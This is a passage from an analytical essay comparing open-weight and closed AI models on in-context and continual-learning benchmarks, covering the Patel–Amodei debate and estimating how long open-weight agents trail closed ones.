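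*AgentLongBench* (2026) found a similar difference on long records of an agent's work. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen3 models fell to negligible scores by a million tokens, while the closed Grok-4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. But another closed model, GPT-4.1, fell below 30 at a million. In *ATLAS* (2026), the open-weight GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points over the same range.

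These models all date from 2025, before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 introduced their more efficient attention. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) compares newer models, including the closed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. Several closed models and some open-weight ones did well on the easier tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. In July, Mozilla still counted long-context retrieval among the areas where closed models led.

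Text length could explain a lag on agent tasks that produce long records, but it explains the lag on CL-bench poorly because the prompts there are much shorter. Dou and colleagues also found that performance fell most steeply with length in a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5. If attention were the main cause, the lag should grow as the text gets longer, and by about as much for a real rulebook as for an invented one.

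### Chips, practice and real use

Developers of proprietary models may also give them more practice at learning. A reinforcement-learning environment is a task with an automatic way to check the result. An environment based on card games could generate new rules each time, so the model would succeed only by working them out. More chips allow more attempts, and more environments make it harder for the model to succeed with a few memorised tricks.

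Data from real use could matter even more. People bring unfamiliar codebases and documents to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and developers can learn from their corrections where the model went wrong. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate, and thinks they may be able to train directly on users' feedback.

Popularity doesn't give developers of open-weight models the same data. By June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were all open-weight. But anyone can host an open-weight model, and its developer doesn't normally see conversations on other companies' servers. Moonshot also had too little computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to use K3 directly, and stopped accepting new subscribers about two days after the launch.

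If this explanation is right, open-weight models should lag most on unfamiliar tasks that require repeated attempts, and the lag should grow as closed developers collect more data. The recent progress of closed models at Epoch AI's board game fits this explanation. The results on ByteDance's day-long tasks fit it less well, because GLM-5.1 improved about as much as GPT-5.5 between the second and twelfth hours. No public experiment shows how much a model's learning gain improves with user data.

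### Why the lag may stay short

Lambert is surprised that closed developers' advantage in computing power didn't widen the gap in late 2025 and early 2026. He thinks open-weight developers have enough talent and chips to keep pace on established benchmarks, and that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to many users.

Followers also save money because they know what is possible. If a leading developer has to try twenty training methods to find one that works, a follower who learns which one worked can skip the other nineteen. Moonshot publishes its methods, so other open-weight developers can build on them. It says that K3's architecture makes training about 2.5 times as efficient overall as K2's. Huang claims that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as older methods get from 40 trillion. Neither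 figure comes from an independent test.

Methods that improve learning in context could spread in the same way, unless they depend on private data. Lambert doubts that restrictions on distillation would decide the outcome and sees funding as the greater risk for open-weight developers. He expects Chinese developers to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. He also believes that American closed developers will eventually pull clearly ahead.

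### Separating the causes

Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing the same open-weight model on familiar and invented material of equal length. They could pair the rulebook of a well-known game with an invented one that has the same number of rules, and ask equally difficult questions about both. Every model may find the invented game harder, so they would also need to test a closed model. The extra drop for the open-weight model is

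(familiar score − invented score, open-weight) − (familiar score − invented score, closed)

Suppose the open-weight model falls from 80% to 50% and the closed model from 85% to 70%. The open-weight model's extra drop is 30 − 15 = 15 points, which suggests a specific weakness on new material. The researchers could then lengthen both rulebooks with irrelevant text. If attention is the problem, the open-weight model should fall further behind on both games as the text grows, while the extra drop stays about the same.

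Yen and colleagues ran the closest existing test. At 128,000 tokens, leading open-weight models scored above 90% at finding facts but often did no better than a naive guess at following changes or learning patterns. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the naive guess gives each move a probability of one third. Finding a fact is a different task from learning a pattern, so unfamiliar material may not explain the drop. Closed models, tested at 512,000 tokens, also did no better than naive guesses on several tasks. The study did not include DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi K3.

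Training towards tests, shallow distillation and too little practice at learning would all cause an extra drop on invented material, so even a well-matched comparison could not show which was responsible. To separate these causes, researchers could train three copies of one open-weight base model with the same amount of computing power: one on problems resembling public tests, one on a closed model's answers, and one in environments whose rules keep changing. Comparing the copies' learning gains on a new set of invented rulebooks would show how much each kind of training contributes.

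## Whether learning in context is a good measure of progress toward capable agents

To use a lag on learning tests as a forecast of when capable open-weight agents will arrive, one has to accept four premises:

1. A capable agent has to learn on the job.
2. Today's models do that learning mainly in context.
3. Tests such as CL-bench measure how well they do it.
4. A lag of some months on the tests therefore means a similar lag in agents.

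Each premise holds for some kinds of work, or some models, and fails for others.

### Does a capable agent have to learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks learning in context is a good measure of progress toward capable agents. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours building tools from language models for his show. He rates their work at five out of ten on tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and says it doesn't improve because his feedback has no lasting effect. He still hires people for these jobs, and he thinks they are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements.

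Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. However good the instructions become, nobody learns to play by reading them. Patel concedes that models do learn within a session. When he rewrites a bad paragraph of an essay they are drafting together, the model's next suggestions improve, but that improvement is lost when the session ends. A written summary saves only part of what the model learned. He has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

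Patel estimates that if progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He would bet at even odds that by 2032 a model will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Amodei disagreed in early 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that few people complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei replied that this supports his view, because if reading the codebase is enough, the model has learned from its prompt what a new engineer needs six months to learn.

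That reply works well for jobs whose knowledge somebody has written down, but it is less convincing for Patel's video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei thinks a model could learn this too, by reading the history of past edits, looking at what viewers write and asking the staff questions. He describes learning in context as similar to human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks that, together with very broad training, it may be enough for most of what people want from agents. He guessed, at about even odds, that an AI editor would match a person with six months' experience within one to three years. Amodei has a commercial interest because he sells these models, but Patel's evidence is also limited, since it is mostly his own experience with models that are now well over a year old.

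AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Amodei answered that practice on many kinds of task should also make models better at tasks nobody trained them for. He pointed to early language models, which were trained on narrow collections of text and did badly on anything else, and to GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle patterns it had never seen, such as guessing a house's price from a list of sizes and prices. If he is right, the spending on environments doesn't indicate how far off learning on the job is.

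Part of the dispute is about what counts as an agent. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks of an agent as an employee or intern one would hire. An employee who never learned anything about the firm would not last, so the first premise is nearly true by this definition. The premise is much weaker if an agent only has to finish a well-described task with tools, which is how most agent tests define success.

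### Task horizons rose without learning from practice

Agents have become much better at well-described tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026, though METR had changed its set of tasks in between. Yet in July 2026 two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played Epoch AI's board game up to 30 times without getting better at it. Models evidently didn't need to learn from practice to handle tasks several times as long.

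METR's description of its tasks explains how this finding and Patel's can both be true. The tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the human times had little or no prior context, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Horizons therefore measure how well a model performs as a newcomer, while Patel's complaint is that the model remains a newcomer. If a task takes a newcomer eight hours and someone who knows the project two, a model with an eight-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing it, but a firm that already employs the expert saves only two hours of work.

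Real work is also messier than the tests. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the Amodei interview, Patel cited a 2025 study of experienced developers working on code they knew well. They felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Missing context would explain this, since the developers knew things about the code that the tools didn't. However, the study can't establish that as the cause, and today's tools are far stronger.

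So the first premise is true of long-term jobs with much unwritten knowledge, but not of self-contained tasks, even long ones. Patel's claim that users are stuck with a model's initial ability is also weaker than it was, because by October the leading closed models had begun to improve with practice at Epoch's board game by keeping better notes. However, they played that one game only ten times, which is far less experience than six months in a job.

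### Where an agent can keep what it learns

An agent can store its experience in the prompt, in notes outside the prompt, or in its weights. The second premise, that today's models learn mainly in context, covers both the prompt and the notes, because a note has no effect until software puts it back into the prompt.

The prompt is the simplest place to store what an agent learns on the job, but months of work may not fit. An employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in 3.75 million words, or roughly five million tokens, over six months (125 working days). Amodei estimates that a million tokens correspond to days or weeks of human learning, and he regards longer prompts as an engineering problem of storing and serving more data. Patel pointed out that prompt lengths had barely grown for about two years, and that users report worse results when prompts get very long. This matters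 especially for open-weight models, because several from 2025 did well at 128,000 tokens but failed at a million. An open-weight agent that learned its job from a five-million-token prompt might therefore lag much further behind proprietary ones than is suggested by CL-bench, whose prompts average 10,400 tokens.

Notes take less space, but the agent has to know what to write down. On Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues split the learning gain into what they call stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when only older knowledge can help. Plasticity is the gain on later problems under the new conditions. In the database task, the tables get new names. An agent shows stability if what it already knew still helps on the first question after the change, and plasticity if it then quickly works out the new names.

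With a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning of any system, but it adapted less well to new information. Systems with the full history and Claude Code adapted best. GPT-5.4 with the full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. An employee needs to both adapt and remember, but a single learning score could rate an agent that forgets everything between projects as highly as one that adapts slowly but remembers. More expensive memory didn't help either. ACE cost the most, an average of $62.80 per run, and had one of the smallest gains, while Gemini 3 Flash with the full history gained about twice as much for $7.60.

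*MemoryBench* (2025) tests whether systems can use feedback from users, which is closer to Patel's problem with his transcripts. It found that existing memory systems use this feedback poorly. However, a language model simulated the users, and real people may give clearer or much vaguer feedback.

Neither benchmark shows much about how changing a model's weights compares with learning in context, since Asawa and colleagues left such methods to later work. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers both approaches. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, uses news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. An automatic pipeline can supply new questions to replace those that have leaked into training data.

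ImprintBench tests six abilities. Imagine that a software library renames its function `load` to `open_file`:

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Give the new name when someone asks for it |
| Temporal update | Stop recommending the old name |
| Referential resolution | Understand "the function that replaced `load`" |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Work out which older programs the change will break |
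| Implicit relevance | Use the new name in code when nobody has mentioned the change |
| Boundary awareness | Admit that it doesn't know about a change it has never seen |

A model that has memorised one sentence about the change can manage the first of these but perhaps none of the others. Implicit relevance is probably the hardest for a system that looks up notes, because nothing in the request indicates what to search for. Training should make the knowledge available everywhere but may not remove the old name. The study found common, systematic failures in both retrieval and retraining methods. So neither has clearly displaced learning in context, which supports the second premise for now. But the premise depends on the methods available in 2026, and several research groups, including Anthropic's, are trying to develop methods that would make it false.

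### Anyone can retrain an open-weight model

If agents come to learn from experience by updating their weights, who can change those weights matters a great deal. A firm that runs an open-weight model can train it on last week's customer complaints whenever it likes, with any method, and without showing the complaints to anyone. With a closed model, the developer decides whether to offer training, for which models and at what price, and it can withdraw the retrained model later.

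Retraining can teach a model things that a prompt doesn't, but it can also make the model worse. In the credit card experiment, retraining taught Qwen2.5-7B which jobs cardholders have, something it had not learned from ten examples in the prompt, but it made Mistral-7B unreliable. A firm that retrains its agent every week needs a way to tell when the new version is worse than the old one.

The advantage is also smaller for the open-weight models that come closest to the closed ones. Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips just to run, and training takes more memory than running. Most firms could retrain only a much smaller model, so they would have to give up a stronger model to get one that learns. If the small model starts 20 points behind and retraining adds 2 points a month, it needs ten months to catch up. Closed developers have lately replaced their leading model about every 51 days,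 and at that rate they would release about six new ones in that time. The firm could reuse its training data on each new open-weight model, but it would have to pay for the training each time.

Developers of closed models also have a potential advantage. Patel points out that AI models, unlike people, can combine what all their copies learn, so that one model in effect learns every job at once. A company that serves millions of users from its own computers is well placed to do this, if its users allow it. The experience of open-weight models stays on thousands of separate machines. Retraining therefore favours open-weight models where an agent mostly needs to know one firm, and closed models where it benefits from seeing many firms. Tests of learning in context measure neither effect because they keep the weights fixed.

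### What learning scores add to general ability

A test could measure learning perfectly and still not help predict how well a model performs as an agent. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so scores on learning tests and agent tests will rise together even if learning has nothing to do with agent performance. A learning score is therefore useful for predicting agent performance only if it improves on a prediction made from general ability alone.

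Let r_AL be the correlation between agent scores and learning scores, r_AG the correlation between agent scores and general ability, and r_LG the correlation between learning scores and general ability. The correlation between agent and learning scores that remains after accounting for general ability is

(r_AL − r_AG × r_LG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_LG²))

If r_AL = 0.80, r_AG = 0.90 and r_LG = 0.85, the partial correlation between the learning test and the agent test, controlling for general ability, is about 0.15. Almost all of the high correlation of 0.80 between the two tests would therefore come from general ability.

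Measuring the remaining correlation takes many models. The original CL-bench study tested ten, and Asawa and colleagues tested only five. With ten models, the standard error is about 0.4, so even a moderately strong correlation could be due to chance. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero would take about 17 models, and more in practice because models from the same developer resemble each other.

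General ability seems to account for most of the differences between models on tests with a large agent component. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous newsletter writer, compared Epoch AI's general index with Artificial Analysis's main index, in which agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. The two are correlated highly enough that one could be used to estimate the other. Kimi K3's score on Artificial Analysis's index implied 158.3 points on Epoch's. A preliminary calculation from individual benchmarks gave 155.5, which is within the estimate's margin of error. Kimi K3 may be a slightly better agent than its general ability suggests, but little difference is left for a learning score to explain.

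However, the two indexes share some of the same kinds of test, and their agent tasks are mostly short. Learning should matter more in long tasks, where an agent can use in the tenth hour what it found out in the first. In ByteDance's restart experiment, which gives a rough estimate of this effect, experience carried over from earlier hours contributed 6.9 points to Claude Opus 4.8's result, or about 16% of its score. Learning's true share is larger, because the model also learned within each two-hour attempt. Even so, most of the difference between two agents on such tasks could come from what they can do at the start.

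Models with higher general ability sometimes do worse on learning tests. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, and on Continual Learning Bench Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less from the full history than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These mismatches may make learning tests useful, since a test that always agreed with the general index would add no information. Researchers could give these pairs of models a long job with unfamiliar rules. If the better learner did better despite its lower general ability, that would be good evidence for the third premise.

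The tests may also measure a different kind of learning from the kind jobs require. CL-bench supplies a complete and correct text, and Continual Learning Bench has models work through tens of problems with clear scores. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last longer. Patel's editors, for example, get occasional remarks about taste over several months and have to work out how to apply them to the next video.

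### How far open-weight agents trail

Measuring the lag directly on agent tasks would be simpler than using learning tests, but METR's time horizons, the obvious measure, cover few open-weight models. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November. Over the next six months it added eight closed models, up to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and no open-weight ones. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and open-weight models take extra work because METR has to find a host that runs them correctly and doesn't store the secret tasks.

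Kimi K2 Thinking was a good model to choose because CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Its time horizon was about an hour, less than half that of GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached roughly the same horizon about 8.4 months before Kimi. The two are so close that Sonnet's true horizon may be slightly shorter than Kimi's. If so, the lag should be measured from o3, the next leading closed model, which makes it 6.7 months.

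An hour at 50% reliability might not seem much of a handicap if the user can simply try again. In a forum post, louismegatron used METR's data to argue that two runs of a cheap Chinese model usually match one run of a leading American one. If a model succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 51% with two runs. Other users doubted that the runs are independent. After looking at the results task by task, louismegatron agreed that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain length of task, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded.

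METR's results for GPT-5 show why it matters whether repeated attempts are independent. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50%. If each attempt were independent, with a 50% chance on every task, two attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. Because the failures are concentrated in the same tasks, two attempts raise it only to 58%, and no number of attempts would take it past 67%. More attempts don't help with a task the model can't do unless it learns from its failures. Learning on the job would matter most on these tasks, but METR's runs are separate, so the model can't carry over what it learns from one to the next.

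A second comparison comes from Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of the summer. These are the lags of the two Kimi models, in months:

| Model | Learning test | General ability | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 (CL-bench) | At least 6.7 (Epoch's index) | 6.7–8.4 (METR's horizon) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 5.3 (ARC-AGI-2) | 4.4–5.3 (Epoch's index) | 1.2–1.6 (Artificial Analysis's index) |

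For Kimi K2 Thinking, the lag on the learning test would have predicted the lag in task horizon well, but the lag on the general index would have predicted it equally well. For Kimi K3, the learning test would have predicted far too long a lag. scaling01, the source of the figures in the last two columns for Kimi K3, prefers Epoch's index and treats Artificial Analysis's as a measure of everyday usefulness. That may be a reason to distrust Artificial Analysis's index as a measure of intelligence, but everyday usefulness is close to what people want from an agent.

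Open-weight models lag by longer on harder agent tasks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and records how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't reach the hardest levels. ExploitBench's tasks are few and all of one kind, so CAISI gives its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern in CAISI's evaluation, trailing on one learning test, ARC-AGI-2, and on two agent tests, one in programming and one in hacking. DeepSeek's own report had included none of the three, so unfamiliarity with the tests could explain the weakness just as well as poor learning.

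The fourth premise therefore assumes a single lag in agents, but the lag ranges from one month to more than eight depending on the task. Learning tests give lags in the middle of that range, so those lags are a reasonable first guess for an unknown agent task but a poor forecast for any particular one.

### What a forecaster can infer

If all four premises hold, and on 1 January 2028 a closed agent first learns an office job as well as a person does, an open-weight agent would follow between mid-May and mid-August, because the learning lags measured so far run from about 4.6 to 7.5 months. Some of those lags are minimums, so later dates are quite possible.

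They also measure how long ago proprietary models reached the same level, whereas this forecast depends on how long open models will take to catch up. On Epoch's index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 about five months behind, but estimated that Chinese models would need about eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai each gave a little under nine months, with Moonshot catching up on 23 December 2026. If learning on the job arrives as a sudden advance, as Mythos did in hacking, the longer estimates are the better guide, and the open-weight agent would appear between September and December 2028.

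For now, the lag matters much less than the starting date. Amodei's guess implies a closed agent of this kind between 2027 and 2029, and Patel's even bet is on 2032. Take a forecaster whose uncertainty about the closed agent has a standard deviation of two years, and whose uncertainty about the lag has one of three months. If the two are independent, the uncertainty about the open-weight agent is

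√(2² + 0.25²) = 2.02 years

Knowing the lag exactly would reduce this uncertainty to 2 years, an improvement of less than 1%. Once a closed agent has shown that it can learn a job, the starting date is known and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the lag. Learning tests therefore help little in predicting when such agents will first exist, but could help considerably in predicting how fast they will spread.

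How the forecast changes depends on which premise fails. If agents can be capable without learning on the job, they don't need a breakthrough, and the learning tests are irrelevant. Closed agents already do self-contained tasks that take people many hours, and open-weight agents should match them after a delay equal to their lag on agent tests.

If agents come to learn by updating their weights, the gap between open and closed agents depends on how much data the method needs. A published method that works with a few thousand records would spread almost at once, and owners of open-weight models might use it before closed developers offered it to customers. A method that needs the combined experience of millions of users could keep closed agents ahead for longer than any lag measured so far.

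If learning scores add no information beyond a measure of general ability, the forecaster can use a general index, which has more data and gives a similar lag of four to six months. If lags on tests don't carry over to agents, as with Kimi K3, the forecaster has to test open-weight agents directly on the kind of work in question.

The forecaster will probably get some warning. Patel expects companies to release an early, flawed form of continual learning well before a complete one, because they have good reason to release any advance quickly. The closed models' recent gains at Epoch's board game may already be a first step. If an open-weight model later gains as much from practice, the time between the two would be the first measured lag in this kind of learning.
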